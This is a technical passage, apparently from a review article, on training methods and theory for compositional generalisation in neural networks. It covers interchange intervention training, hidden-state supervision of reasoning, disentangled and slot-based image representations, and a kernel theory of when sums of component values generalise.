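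### Interchange intervention training

In interchange intervention training (IIT), the loss depends on whether the network uses an intermediate result. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) train a network so that changing its hidden state affects its output in the same way that changing the corresponding variable in a symbolic program affects the program's output.

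Suppose the task is to compute (a + b) × c. The program first computes the sum S = a + b and then the answer S × c. The researcher chooses a group of hidden units to hold S. One training step then works as follows:

1. Draw two inputs, a base such as (1 + 2) × 4 and a source such as (5 + 3) × 2.
2. Run the program on the base, but replace its sum, 3, with the source's sum, 8. The answer changes from 12 to 8 × 4 = 32.
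3. Run the network on the source and copy the activations of the chosen units.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite the chosen units with the copy, and let the later layers continue from there.
5. Compare the output with 32 and adjust the weights to reduce the difference.

If the output is still 12, the later layers do not use the chosen units. If it is 16, the units carry the source's final answer instead of its sum. The network outputs 32 only if the later layers take the sum from the chosen units and the number 4 from elsewhere.

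The usual alternative, multi-task training, trains a small classifier to read the sum from the same units. The classifier's loss could be zero in both failing cases, since the sum might be readable but unused, or stored next to the final answer.

The IIT loss adds up the mismatches over pairs of inputs:

loss = Σ mismatch(program's answer after the swap, network's answer after the swap)

The loss is backpropagated through both runs of the network, because the copied activations came from the run on the source input. If the loss is zero for every pair, the program is what Geiger and colleagues call a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that every swap has the same effect in the program and the network. Their interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two give the same answer. It can be low even when the network makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs. Their smallest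 example network computes whether two inputs are both true. It gets all four cases right but matches the program on only 26 of 32 swaps.

#### Handwritten digits

In the first of three experiments, the input is a square of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer to the digit the network must name. Values from 0 to 3 select the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The training data never has a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, and the bottom positions have similar gaps.

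| Training | Accuracy on new combinations | Matching swaps, training data | Matching swaps, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0 | 88.8 | 20.6 |
| Multi-task | 0.0 | 89.4 | 20.5 |
| Data augmentation | 90.9 | 98.9 | 92.0 |
| IIT, same-position swaps only | 0.1 | 99.5 | 16.9 |
| IIT | 93.9 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.0 | 99.1 | 96.6 |

The full method also swaps activations between positions, for example by copying those for a 1 at the top left into the units for the top right. These swaps are essential. With same-position swaps only, the network matched the program on 99.5% of swaps in the training data but still failed on almost every new combination. It had the intended causal structure only for the digits it had seen in each position.

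Swaps between positions fill the gaps in the training data by creating the activations for a 1 at the top right, and the program supplies the correct answer. Data augmentation does the same with images, by swapping quarters between two examples and using the program to label the result. The two methods are nearly the same here because the chosen units are close to the input, where each quarter of the layer depends mostly on its own digit. Their scores are also close, at 93.9% and 90.9%.

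#### Navigation and inference

The second experiment used ReaSCAN, a successor to gSCAN. Each test uses something left out of training, such as yellow squares, small cylinders, or targets to the south-west. The table gives the percentage of fully correct action sequences over three seeds, with the spread between seeds.

| Training | New colour | New size | New direction | Longer routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
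| Plain | 56.0 ± 6.3 | 41.7 ± 6.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 5.7 ± 3.4 |
| Multi-task | 76.9 ± 5.0 | 39.5 ± 7.7 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 9.1 ± 5.3 |
| IIT | 74.1 ± 6.0 | 65.7 ± 4.3 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 10.2 ± 6.1 |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.4 ± 0.9 | 74.8 ± 0.0 | 14.7 ± 3.5 | 25.8 ± 0.4 |

IIT clearly beat multi-task training on new sizes, by 26 points, but not on the other three tests. Combining them worked best throughout.

The third experiment fine-tuned BERT to judge how two artificial sentences relate, as in "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The intermediate variable was the relation between the two verb phrases. When the variable was assigned to the sixth layer or later, IIT brought both accuracy and matching swaps close to 100%. Data augmentation also produced perfect accuracy, but with very few matching swaps. The network trained with augmentation therefore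 generalised without the intended structure in the chosen units, although it may have computed the same relation elsewhere.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies IIT to blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. Choosing the units is difficult in practice. Geiger and colleagues found that the choice strongly affects performance, and that later layers did not work for the digits. Trying several choices gives IIT a form of tuning that the plain network doesn't get.

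### Extra labels or better structure?

All these losses give the network extra information as well as imposing structure on its hidden states. Jiang and Bansal's counters show how SCAN's grammar divides a command, and the meta-targets show which relations to look for. A network might generalise better because it has this information, whatever form its hidden states take. A control with shuffled labels can't separate the two explanations, because shuffling removes both the information and the structure. Separating them requires a control that provides the same information without constraining the hidden states.

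The methods that Geiger and colleagues compared differ in what they supply:

| Training | Labels for intermediate results | Answers for swapped combinations | Later layers must use the chosen units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task | yes | no | no |
| Data augmentation | no | yes | no |
| IIT | only indirectly | yes | yes |

The comparison with multi-task training shows that making an intermediate result readable is often not enough. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of using that result, because IIT also supplies answers for swapped combinations. On ReaSCAN, a swap can move "small" from "small square" into "big cylinder". The program then gives the route to a small cylinder, which is the combination that the size test withholds. The training formula doesn't exclude such swaps, so they could explain the 26-point lead.

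Data augmentation is the better control because it supplies answers for swapped combinations without constraining the hidden states. It came within three points of IIT on the digits and matched it on the sentences. Geiger and colleagues don't report how much the digit results varied between runs, and they report no augmentation result for ReaSCAN, where it would be most informative. On this evidence, IIT makes a network's workings much easier to interpret, but its causal structure adds little to generalisation beyond what the extra answers provide. The control is imperfect because swapping inputs and swapping hidden states don't produce exactly the same training examples.

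### The same steps in text and in hidden states

Work on reasoning in language models since 2024 allows another comparison, between supervising intermediate steps as text and supervising them in the hidden states. Chain-of-thought training teaches a model to write out the steps. A loss on the hidden states can supply roughly the same information without requiring the model to write it.

Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, trained small transformers on chains of arithmetic modulo 23, such as x₇ = 20, x₄₂ = 2, x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂. Their network applies the same block of layers repeatedly. After the first pass, the loss requires the hidden states to give x₇ and x₄₂, and after the second pass also x₂₃ = 22:

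loss = Σ over passes t, Σ over variables computable within t passes, of cross-entropy(predicted value, true value)

All the networks trained on problems with up to 32 variables. Chain-of-thought models solved nearly all problems of that size and some with about 40 variables, but their accuracy fell rapidly on larger ones. Supervising the hidden states worked better, though accuracy slowly declined as problems grew. When Altabaa and colleagues also converted the hidden states to discrete symbols between passes and trained the network to correct deliberately inserted errors, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 128 variables. With the conversion, each pass receives only the decoded symbols, so the network can't bypass its intermediate results.

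This is a very large gain from the same kind of step information. But the chain-of-thought models were ordinary transformers, while the supervised networks reused one block and ran it more times on deeper problems. The methods compared don't include a network with this flexible depth trained without step labels, so much of the gain may come from the architecture.

*SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds on Coconut and CODI, two methods that train a language model to reason in a short series of hidden vectors instead of text. Both already learn from written solution steps. SIM-CoT keeps their design fixed and adds a second network, used only in training, which must reconstruct each written step from the corresponding vector. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems with and without this network.

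| Model and method | Problems like those in training | Average of three other problem sets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 36.6 → 44.8 | 42.6 → 46.9 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.0 → 42.6 | 48.0 → 48.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 33.2 → 42.2 | 38.0 → 47.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 52.7 → 56.1 | 55.8 → 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CODI | 61.1 → 64.1 | 64.4 → 65.2 |

The written steps were already part of training, so these gains probably don't come from new information. They are large for Coconut, but at most one point for CODI on the other problem sets, which don't specifically test new combinations. The loss may also help by keeping the reasoning vectors different from one another. Wei and colleagues found that Coconut's accuracy could fall to 12.5% when they gave it five reasoning vectors, because the vectors became nearly identical. A penalty that kept them different without using symbolic targets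 might prevent that too.

Supplying an intermediate result can also fail completely. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned language models on invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then asked for an immediate answer to questions such as which city Russ's spouse was born in. The models recalled the separate facts perfectly but combined them no better than chance. For Llama 3 8B, they added a loss to push the hidden state after layer 10 of 32, at the words for Russ's spouse, toward representing Hay, but the model still could not combine the facts.

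One possible reason is that the model had learned Hay's birthplace only from questions containing the word "Hay", and a hidden state that represents Hay halfway through the network may not trigger the same recall. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives this some support. It changed only the training data for models like GPT-2, presenting each separate fact in a format compatible with its use as the second step of a question. After long training, accuracy on new combinations rose from near zero to 100%, without any training loss applied to the hidden states.

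## Separate latent factors in image models

Researchers who work with artificial images usually render them from a list of factors, such as shape, colour and position, so they know exactly what a disentangled representation should contain. They can push a network toward such a representation with a regulariser or give it one as input. The second approach is the stricter test because the structure is certain to be there. Networks with perfectly separated factors can still fail on new combinations, although *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) describes it as a common view that disentangled representations are sufficient for handling them. The methods that work also control how later layers combine the factors or add training examples.

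### Early tests of disentanglement

Most early tests used autoencoders. An encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, called latents, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. A popular version, the β-VAE, adds a regulariser:

loss = reconstruction error + β × information penalty

The penalty limits how much information the latents carry about the image. Researchers raise β in the hope that each factor will get its own latent.

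Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, trained β-VAEs and a close variant on 10% of the images in two datasets, one of simple shapes and one of photographs of a robot arm holding an object. The other 90% showed new combinations of familiar factors. They then froze each network and trained a linear model on a few labelled images to predict the factors from its hidden states. Raising β made generalisation worse, and standard measures of disentanglement did not correlate with accuracy on new combinations. The layers just before and after the latents gave better results than the latents. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, similarly conclude from two studies led by Milton Montero and from *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize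 Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) that a network can recover the factors of familiar combinations and still fail on new ones.

The effect of β is ambiguous evidence against separate factors, because a higher β also removes information from the latents, which could lower accuracy however the latents are arranged. There is also some evidence for separate factors. According to Uselis and colleagues, 2024 research found that CLIP models with more disentangled representations were more accurate on unseen pairs of attributes and objects, although this is only a correlation across pretrained models.

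*Independent Density Estimation* (2025) changed the representation directly. Its model receives a disentangled vector for each of several images and picks the image that matches a description. Rotating the vectors mixes the factors without destroying any information. Accuracy fell under rotation, then recovered as the angle went from 45° to 90°, where the factors separate again. So this model needed separate factors, but a model whose design doesn't assume them might not.

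### A decoder that starts with separate factors

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, trained a decoder without an encoder. The decoder received the horizontal position x and the vertical position y of a blurred spot as completely separate inputs, and was trained to draw the spot in an image of 28 by 28 pixels. In one version, 28 inputs encoded x and another 28 encoded y. In another, each coordinate was a single number.

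The training images leave out every spot centred in a large square in the middle or, in some experiments, in a corner. Every value of x and of y still occurs in training, so only the pairs are new. For pairs from the held-out square, the decoder typically drew several spots instead of one, and it partly succeeded only near the square's edge. It failed with all four coordinate encodings that Liang and colleagues tried, and a fully connected network failed in much the same way as a convolutional one.

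#### Superposed training images

Suppose the held-out square covers positions 10 to 18 in both directions, and the decoder is tested on a spot at (14, 14). Training included spots with x = 14 only where y was below 10 or above 18, and spots with y = 14 only where x was below 10 or above 18. The decoder tends to add such images together, so its output might have spots at (14, 9), (14, 19), (9, 14) and (19, 14).

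Liang and colleagues checked this by running the decoder twice, first with the correct x and the average training code for y, then with the correct y and the average code for x. The sum of the two outputs closely matched the decoder's output for the held-out pair.

They also compared the new outputs with the training images. The pattern of similarities resembled

similarity = κₓ + κᵧ − κₓκᵧ

where κₓ is 1 if two images have the same x and 0 otherwise, and κᵧ does the same for y. This equals 1 if either coordinate matches. The decoder had in effect learned "x or y", while a correct drawing requires "x and y".

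The same thing happened with a single factor. Liang and colleagues trained a network to draw a handwritten 4 at any angle except those between 160° and 200°. For the missing angles, it drew a blend of the images at 160° and 200°.

#### How later layers mix the factors

To find out where the separation breaks down, Liang and colleagues measured how the hidden state at each layer moves when one coordinate changes slightly. If u is the direction and size of the movement for x, and v is the same for y, then

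factorisation = 1 − |u·v| / (u·u + v·v)

The score is 1 if the two movements are perpendicular and 0.5, its lowest possible value, if they are identical. For example, if u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7.

The score fell with depth, and linear models predicted the coordinates less accurately from deeper layers. When the input was two numbers, the drop was sharper in shallow networks, which have only a few layers to expand them into 784 pixels. Liang and colleagues attribute the mixing to the hole in the training data, which the layers can match only by stretching and folding the space of positions. The distortion was especially strong in the held-out region.

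The task does not require mixing. A set of correct images would score almost exactly 1, because moving a round spot sideways and moving it upwards change the pixels in perpendicular directions. But the mixing may not cause the failure. In the experiment with the rotated 4, the hidden states stayed smooth at every layer, and the network still blended training images.

The spot test is also unusually hard. Pixels in the middle of the held-out square stay almost blank in every training image, so the decoder never learns to fill them. Lake and Baroni's networks probably succeeded on "turn left" because its action appeared in the outputs of other commands, but this decoder has no comparable examples. If the held-out combination were a red square, the decoder would already have drawn both red objects and squares, and it might fail less badly.

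#### Stripes as building blocks

Liang and colleagues found two remedies. Both get the network to turn each coordinate into its own image, with a vertical stripe for x and a horizontal stripe for y, so that the stripes cross where the spot should be.

One remedy changes the architecture and adds a regulariser. Each of the 56 coordinate values gets its own learned grid of 28 by 28 numbers, which feeds into the later layers. This alone was not enough. The grid for x = 14 had no reason to contain a stripe in rows where training never placed a spot at x = 14, and the signal broke up there. Liang and colleagues therefore wrote each grid as a sum of components, each made of a column vector, a row vector and a strength, and penalised two properties of them:

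loss = reconstruction error + η₁ × entropy of the strengths + η₂ × variance within the vectors

The entropy is low when one component dominates. Two equally strong components give an entropy of 0.69, while shares of 99% and 1% give 0.06. The variance penalty pushes the numbers within each vector to be similar, which discourages a gap in the stripe at the held-out rows.

Liang and colleagues report the errors only as a plot. The network with neither penalty had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones. The entropy penalty alone slightly lowered the error on new positions. The variance penalty alone lowered it a great deal but raised the error on familiar positions. Using both penalties gave the lowest error on new positions and kept the error on familiar ones low. So a regulariser can improve generalisation even when the factors are already separate. However, the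 variance penalty comes close to building in the rule that x has the same effect in every row, which is most of what the network needs to pass the test.

The other remedy only adds training data, with one stripe image for each coordinate value. A network trained on these 56 stripes alone drew a cross at the right place for held-out pairs, although it had never seen x and y combined. When some spots from outside the held-out region were added to the training data, the network drew proper spots instead of crosses.

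Adding stripes also reduced the number of images needed for 90% accuracy. That number grew roughly as N³ with spots alone, where N is the width of the image, but only roughly as N with stripes. About 7N spots and 2N stripes were enough, or 252 images for N = 28. Accuracy depends only on where the image has its peak, so a cross counts as correct. The stripes also run through the held-out square, so the network is trained to fill those pixels.

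#### The limit on regularising one layer

A regulariser applied at one layer can at best give a decoder the separated factors that this one had from the start. Adding it here would not have prevented the failure, because its penalty would have been zero throughout training. Later layers that are free to learn anything that fits the training data may still learn to superpose memorised examples.

How much this matters depends on the task, as Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory also implies. Kharitonov and Baroni's listeners generalised well from a compositional code when they only had to output the two attributes separately, whereas drawing a spot requires combining them.

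Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, kept the factors separate and varied the layer that processes them. The network receives descriptions of two objects and must copy one attribute, such as colour, from one object to the other. In one experiment, training left out red squares. An attention layer based on Smolensky's tensor products, which keep each value tied to its role, had lower error on the held-out combinations than an ordinary attention layer or a residual network. It kept this advantage when two of the factors interacted. The inputs were the same, so the difference came from how the layers processed them. But the new layer's operations closely match the task, and the experiments used only single layers, so the advantage may not carry over to deep networks.

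### A guarantee for scenes of separate objects

Wiedemer and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder will handle every new combination of familiar objects. In their set-up, each object in a scene has its own part of the latent vector, called a slot, which holds the object's position, size, colour and shape.

The proof needs an additive decoder, which draws each slot as a separate image and adds the images together:

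image = φ₁(slot 1) + φ₂(slot 2)

Slot 2 does not affect how the decoder draws slot 1, so a decoder that has learned to draw each object correctly also draws new combinations of those objects correctly.

The encoder has no such restriction. It may misread an image of a new combination even though the decoder could have drawn that image. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore add a compositional consistency loss:

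1. Encode two training images into slots.
2. Build a new scene by taking each slot at random from one image or the other.
3. Decode the new slots into an image.
4. Encode this image, and match the resulting slots to those from step 2, since their order may have changed.
5. Penalise the squared distance between the two sets of slots.

Suppose one image has a square at height 2 and a circle at height 7, and another has a square at height 5 and a circle at height 9. A recombined scene might have the square at 2 and the circle at 9. If the encoder outputs heights of 2.5 and 8 for this scene, the loss is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25.

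This resembles the swaps in interchange intervention training, where a symbolic program had to supply the correct answers. Here the recombined slots are the correct answer, so the method needs no labels and no real images of new combinations. But it needs a decoder that already draws new combinations correctly. With a decoder like the one Liang and colleagues studied, the loss would train the encoder on wrong images.

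The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each pixel depends on at most one object at a time, which rules out shadows, reflections and overlapping objects.
- The pixels of an object share information, so the object does not fall apart into independent pieces.
- Training covers every possible state of each object, though not every combination, and the combinations it covers form a convex set, which means that any point between two of them also belongs to the set.
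- The decoder is additive, and on the training images each pixel depends on only one slot.
- The reconstruction error and the consistency loss both reach exactly zero.

Under the last assumption, any positive regulariser weight works, because a weighted sum of two zero losses is zero. Real networks never quite reach zero loss, so the weight still matters for them.

#### The ablation

Wiedemer and colleagues tested each ingredient in Slot Attention, a widely used model for separating objects. The images showed two shapes that never overlapped. The standard decoder makes the slots compete for each pixel, so it is not additive. For new combinations, the table gives R² values (maximum 1) for how well the slots matched the true objects and how well the model rebuilt the image. All versions scored 0.99 on familiar combinations.

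| Version | Slots match objects | Image rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 ± 0.09 | 0.71 ± 0.02 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 ± 0.05 | 0.72 ± 0.02 |
| Additive decoder and consistency loss | 0.92 ± 0.03 | 0.79 ± 0.07 |
| The same, with fixed starting values for the slots | 0.94 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |

Without the consistency loss, the additive decoder made almost no difference to the full model. Error maps show that this was because the encoder did not supply the right slots for new combinations. The decoder could draw those combinations when it received the right slots. Adding the loss improved the match between slots and objects by 0.09, more than the spread in either condition.

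The largest gain in image reconstruction came from replacing Slot Attention's random starting values with fixed ones. The ablation doesn't include fixed values without the consistency loss, or the loss with the standard decoder, so it can't show how much each ingredient contributes by itself. A useful control would re-encode slots from a single image without recombining them. If that helped as much as recombining them, the new combinations would not be the reason for the gain.

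### Allowing the parts to interact

An additive decoder suits objects that stay apart, but it can't combine two attributes of the same object. If one slot held x and the other held y, adding their images would produce a cross, which is what Liang and colleagues' network drew after training on stripes alone. Whole objects also interact in most photographs, by covering each other and casting shadows.

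*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) extended the guarantee to some interactions. It starts from the idea that the parts of one object depend on each other in more complex ways than separate objects do. For example, a car can move without changing the street around it, but its front half can't move without its back half.

They define the complexity of an interaction through derivatives. Suppose a is a number from one slot, b is a number from another, and p is the brightness of a pixel:

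- With no interaction, p depends on a or on b, but never on both.
- With a first-order interaction, such as p = a² + b, both matter, but changing b does not alter the effect of a.
- With a second-order interaction, such as p = a² + b + ab, the effect of a depends on b in a simple, linear way.

Brady and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, a network that separates the slots correctly in training will also do so for every new combination if neither the true images nor the decoder has interactions between slots above second order. This is because the interaction terms must then be polynomials of low degree, and the values of such a polynomial in a small region determine it everywhere, just as two points determine a straight line. They expect the result to hold for higher orders too. Even then, it wouldn't cover the spot if x and y are in separate slots, because the spot's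 brightness is a bell curve in x multiplied by a bell curve in y, and that product has interactions of every order.

Brady and colleagues use attention to limit the interactions between slots, as the theory suggests. Their decoder is a transformer that gives each pixel a set of attention weights over the slots. The penalty for each pixel is the sum of the products of the weights for every pair of different slots. A pixel with weights of 0.5 on each of two slots has a penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09. A pixel's penalty is zero only if it attends to a single slot. The researchers combine this penalty with the β-VAE's information penalty, because the theory also requires the network to use no more latents than it needs.

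They trained with three seeds on two sets of artificial scenes. Sprites has flat shapes that hardly interact, and CLEVR6 has solid objects with shadows and reflections. In the table, "separation" measures how well the way pixels are divided among slots matches the real objects, and "exclusivity" measures the degree to which each pixel depends on only one slot. Both have a maximum of 100.

| Added losses | Sprites, separation | Sprites, exclusivity | CLEVR6, separation | CLEVR6, exclusivity |
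|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 ± 3.4 | 57.0 ± 6.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 54.8 ± 2.9 |
| Attention penalty | 82.8 ± 2.9 | 73.8 ± 3.3 | 79.2 ± 10.4 | 51.6 ± 4.8 |
| Information penalty | 92.6 ± 1.6 | 92.8 ± 0.7 | 96.6 ± 0.3 | 80.3 ± 0.3 |
| Both | 93.6 ± 0.5 | 95.0 ± 1.7 | 96.5 ± 0.3 | 83.8 ± 1.0 |

The information penalty accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the attention penalty raised exclusivity by two to four points and hardly changed separation. On CLEVR6, the attention penalty alone seems to have made separation worse. Brady and colleagues found that the information penalty can reduce interactions between slots on its own, which may be why the attention penalty adds so little.

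More exclusivity is not always better. A model with a more restrictive decoder scored 95.3 on CLEVR6 but did not draw the reflections, which the model with both penalties drew.

These results show only whether the penalties changed the hidden states as intended. Brady and colleagues did not test their model on new combinations. Their theorem requires the limit on interactions to hold for new combinations too, but their penalties act only on training images. They leave that problem for later work.

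### Recognising new pairs in photographs

In compositional zero-shot recognition, a model must name an attribute and an object in a photograph when that pair never appeared in training, such as a green apple after training on red apples and green bananas. Many recent systems start from CLIP, which represents images and text in the same vector space. One of them, Troika, adds small trainable modules called disentanglers, which extract one set of features for the attribute and another for the object.

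He, Li and Chen (2026), in *FlowComposer*, retrained Troika without its disentanglers. They also tested how well the original system had separated attribute features from object features, by trying to predict the object from the attribute features and the attribute from the object features. The scores in the first two rows are harmonic means of the accuracy on seen and unseen pairs. The other rows give percentages, with chance accuracy in brackets.

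| | MIT-States | UT-Zappos | C-GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with disentanglers | 39.2 | 55.4 | 29.7 |
| Score without disentanglers | 36.8 | 51.4 | 28.0 |
| Object named from attribute features | 3.87 (0.47) | 14.9 (8.14) | 2.36 (0.05) |
| Attribute named from object features | 6.3 (1.13) | 7.69 (5.74) | 2.12 (0.25) |

Removing the disentanglers lowered the score by 1.7 to 4.0 points. Troika's scores vary by only about 0.2 to 0.5 points between seeds, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Each set of features still carried some information about the other factor, so separation can apparently be useful even when it is incomplete.

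The leakage may be less serious than it looks, because He et al. assume that perfectly separate features would do no better than chance, but attributes and objects are correlated in the world. MIT-States has 115 attributes and 245 objects, which could form 28,175 pairs, and its test set contains only 800 of them. Something mouldy is more likely to be a tomato than a truck, so even a feature that perfectly encoded the attribute and nothing else could give some information about the object. The leakage is also small compared with Troika's 45.2% accuracy at predicting MIT-States objects from its object features.

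It's less clear that the disentanglers helped by separating the factors. Removing them also removes trainable weights, and He and colleagues did not try modules of the same size that leave the factors mixed. The harmonic mean combines accuracy on seen and unseen pairs, so its drop could reflect weaker recognition in general.

Another experiment by He and colleagues deals better with both problems. FlowComposer adds two networks to Troika, one to move the attribute features toward the matching text and one to do the same for the object features. A third network, the composer, combines these two movements into one for the whole pair. In the experiment, they replaced the composer with a network trained directly on whole pairs. They kept the attribute and object networks, but the system no longer built its representation of the pair from them. The best accuracy on seen pairs hardly changed, falling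 from 51.5% to 51.0% on MIT-States and from 71.1% to 70.1% on UT-Zappos. On unseen pairs it fell from 53.2% to 48.7% on MIT-States and from 74.9% to 60.6% on UT-Zappos, below plain Troika in both cases. They think the replacement overfitted to the pairs it was trained on.

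## What theory says about when compositional representations suffice

Representing factors separately helped some image models and not others, depending largely on what the later layers had to compute from them. Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory makes this precise for models with a fixed representation, where only the final readout is trained. Such a model can handle new combinations only if the right answer is a sum of values for parts it saw in training. Adding two numbers meets this condition, but judging whether two things belong to the same group does not. Even when a task meets the condition, the training data can lead the model to a wrong answer. A 2026 theorem about image encoders shows that a certain kind of reliable generalisation requires a compositional representation, but it covers a narrower task.

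### Answers built from similarity

A kernel model answers by comparing a new input x with every training example xᵢ:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ × K(x, xᵢ)

Here aᵢ is a learned weight, positive or negative, and K measures the similarity of the two inputs as the dot product of their representations. Gradient descent produces a model of this form when it trains a linear readout, initialised at zero, on a fixed representation. Very wide neural networks and networks with large starting weights behave roughly the same way, because their hidden states hardly change during training.

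If the inputs are coloured shapes, K takes only three values in a compositionally structured representation: κ₀ for two objects with nothing in common, κ₁ for objects that share one attribute, and κ₂ for identical objects. Factored vectors give 0, 1 and 2. The definition also allows values such as 0, 2 and 5, where a complete match counts for more than two single matches. Lippl and Stachenfeld chose this definition so that a model can generalise only from shared components. If the representation made red more similar to orange than to blue, the model could use that similarity instead.

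### Why the answer is a sum

Take a model that has trained on various coloured shapes but never on a red square. Each training example shares redness with the red square, or squareness, or nothing. The model's answer is therefore

f(red square) = κ₀ × (sum of all weights) + (κ₁ − κ₀) × (sum of weights of red examples) + (κ₁ − κ₀) × (sum of weights of square examples)

The first term is the same for every input, the second depends only on "red" and the third only on "square". So, with the constant absorbed into either part,

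f = f₁(colour) + f₂(shape) on new pairs

A familiar object also matches one training example completely. This adds (κ₂ − 2κ₁ + κ₀) times that example's weight, which is a value for the specific pair:

f = f₁(colour) + f₂(shape) + f₁₂(colour, shape) on training pairs

With similarities of 0, 2 and 5, the multiplier is 5 − 4 + 0 = 1, and f₁₂ lets the model fit any training labels. With factored vectors, the multiplier is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, so the model can use only f₁ and f₂, even during training.

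The theorem extends this to any number of components. The model's answer is the sum of one value per component and one per combination of components that occurred together in training. For example, if a model is trained on large red circles and small red squares, then tested on a large red square, it can use values for "large red" and "red square", but not for "large square".

### Which tasks a sum can solve

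Addition is the easiest case. If one symbol stands for 2 and another for 3, the model needs f₁ = 2 for the first and f₂ = 3 for the second. It will then output 5 even if the two symbols never appeared together in training.

In a context-dependent task, one component determines which of the others matters. Suppose a model answers questions about colour, where red means yes and blue means no, and about shape, where circle means yes and square means no. The training data contains no blue circles.

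| Object | Correct answer about colour | Correct answer about shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | yes | yes |
| Red square | yes | no |
| Blue square | no | no |
| Blue circle (new) | no | yes |

A sum can solve this by giving a value to each pair of a question and an attribute. The colour question paired with red is +1, with blue is −1, and with any shape is 0. The shape question paired with a shape is +1 or −1, and with any colour is 0. For the blue circle, the colour question gives −1 + 0, which means no, and the shape question gives 0 + 1, which means yes. These pairs all occurred in training, so a kernel model can in principle find this solution.

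Purely factored vectors cannot support it, because they provide no values for pairs of components. The colour question must have a higher value than the shape question for the model to get the red square right, but a lower value for it to get the blue circle right. A model with values only for single components must therefore get at least one of these four answers wrong.

There is also a version that no kernel model of this type can solve. Suppose "hue" means the same as "colour", but training never asks about the hue of a blue object. The model has no value for "hue question, blue" and can't use the one for "colour question, blue" instead.

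Transitive equivalence is impossible too. Say A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another. Training shows that A matches B, B matches C, D matches E and E matches F, but B doesn't match E. A person can work out the remaining pairs. If a positive answer means "same group", four of the new pairs require

- f₁(A) + f₂(C) > 0
- f₁(D) + f₂(F) > 0
- f₁(A) + f₂(F) < 0
- f₁(D) + f₂(C) < 0

The first two lines add up to f₁(A) + f₁(D) + f₂(C) + f₂(F), and so do the last two. That total would have to be both positive and negative, so no set of values works, however long the model trains.

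Ranking looks similar but is solvable. If A beats B and B beats C, the model can give each item a rank and answer with the difference, r(A) − r(C), which is a sum. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, added an exception to the ranking, such as E beating C when the items otherwise run in order from A to G. Kernel models can learn ranks that carry over to new pairs such as B and F, while f₁₂ stores the exception. The model cannot learn the exception from purely factored vectors, and it cannot generalise if it represents only whole pairs. Between these extremes, success depends on the exact similarities between representations. Cheng and Lippl also fine-tuned language models on ordered relations. These models followed the transitive rule but made the kinds of systematic mistakes the theory predicts.

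A regulariser that eliminated f₁₂ would take away the model's means of learning exceptions, which are common in natural language.

### Memorisation leak

Even when the right answer is a sum, training may not find the right values. Of all the readout weights that fit the training data, gradient descent finds those with the smallest sum of squares. These weights tend to spread an answer over every available term, including f₁₂.

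Suppose the model must add two symbols that are each worth 3. On a training pair, it may compute the correct total as 2.5 + 2.5 + 1, where the final 1 is f₁₂. On a new pair of symbols that are also worth 3 each, f₁₂ is missing, so the model answers 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. It doesn't show up in the training error, because the model fits the training data perfectly.

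They derive its exact size for one family of addition tasks. Training includes every pair in which at least one symbol comes from a set of p reference symbols, and the symbol values average zero. The answer on a new pair is then m times the true total, where

m = ps / (1 + (p − 2)s) and s = (κ₁ − κ₀) / (κ₂ − κ₀)

The quantity s measures how much sharing one component adds to similarity, relative to sharing both. For factored vectors s is 0.5, which makes m equal to 1 and removes the leak. If the similarities are 0, 2 and 5 for inputs that share neither, one and both components, s is 0.4. With one reference symbol, m is then 0.67, so a true total of 6 comes out as 4. With four reference symbols, m rises to 0.89. These results are the same whether the new values lie inside or outside the range of the reference symbols.

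Here the theory supports regularisation, since pushing s towards 0.5 should improve addition. But it would also weaken the values for pairs that context-dependent tasks need. The regularisation would also have to affect the layer that feeds the readout, because random layers of infinite width preserve the structure of their input but change s. In very deep random networks with ReLU activations, s approaches zero and the model becomes a lookup table.

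### Shortcut bias

In the table of coloured shapes, two of the three training answers about colour are yes, and two of the three about shape are no. A model could therefore take a shortcut and answer yes to every colour question and no to every shape question. These answers are correct for four of the six training items, and the model can memorise the other two using values specific to the full combination of question, colour and shape. On blue circles, the shortcut gives the wrong answer to both questions.

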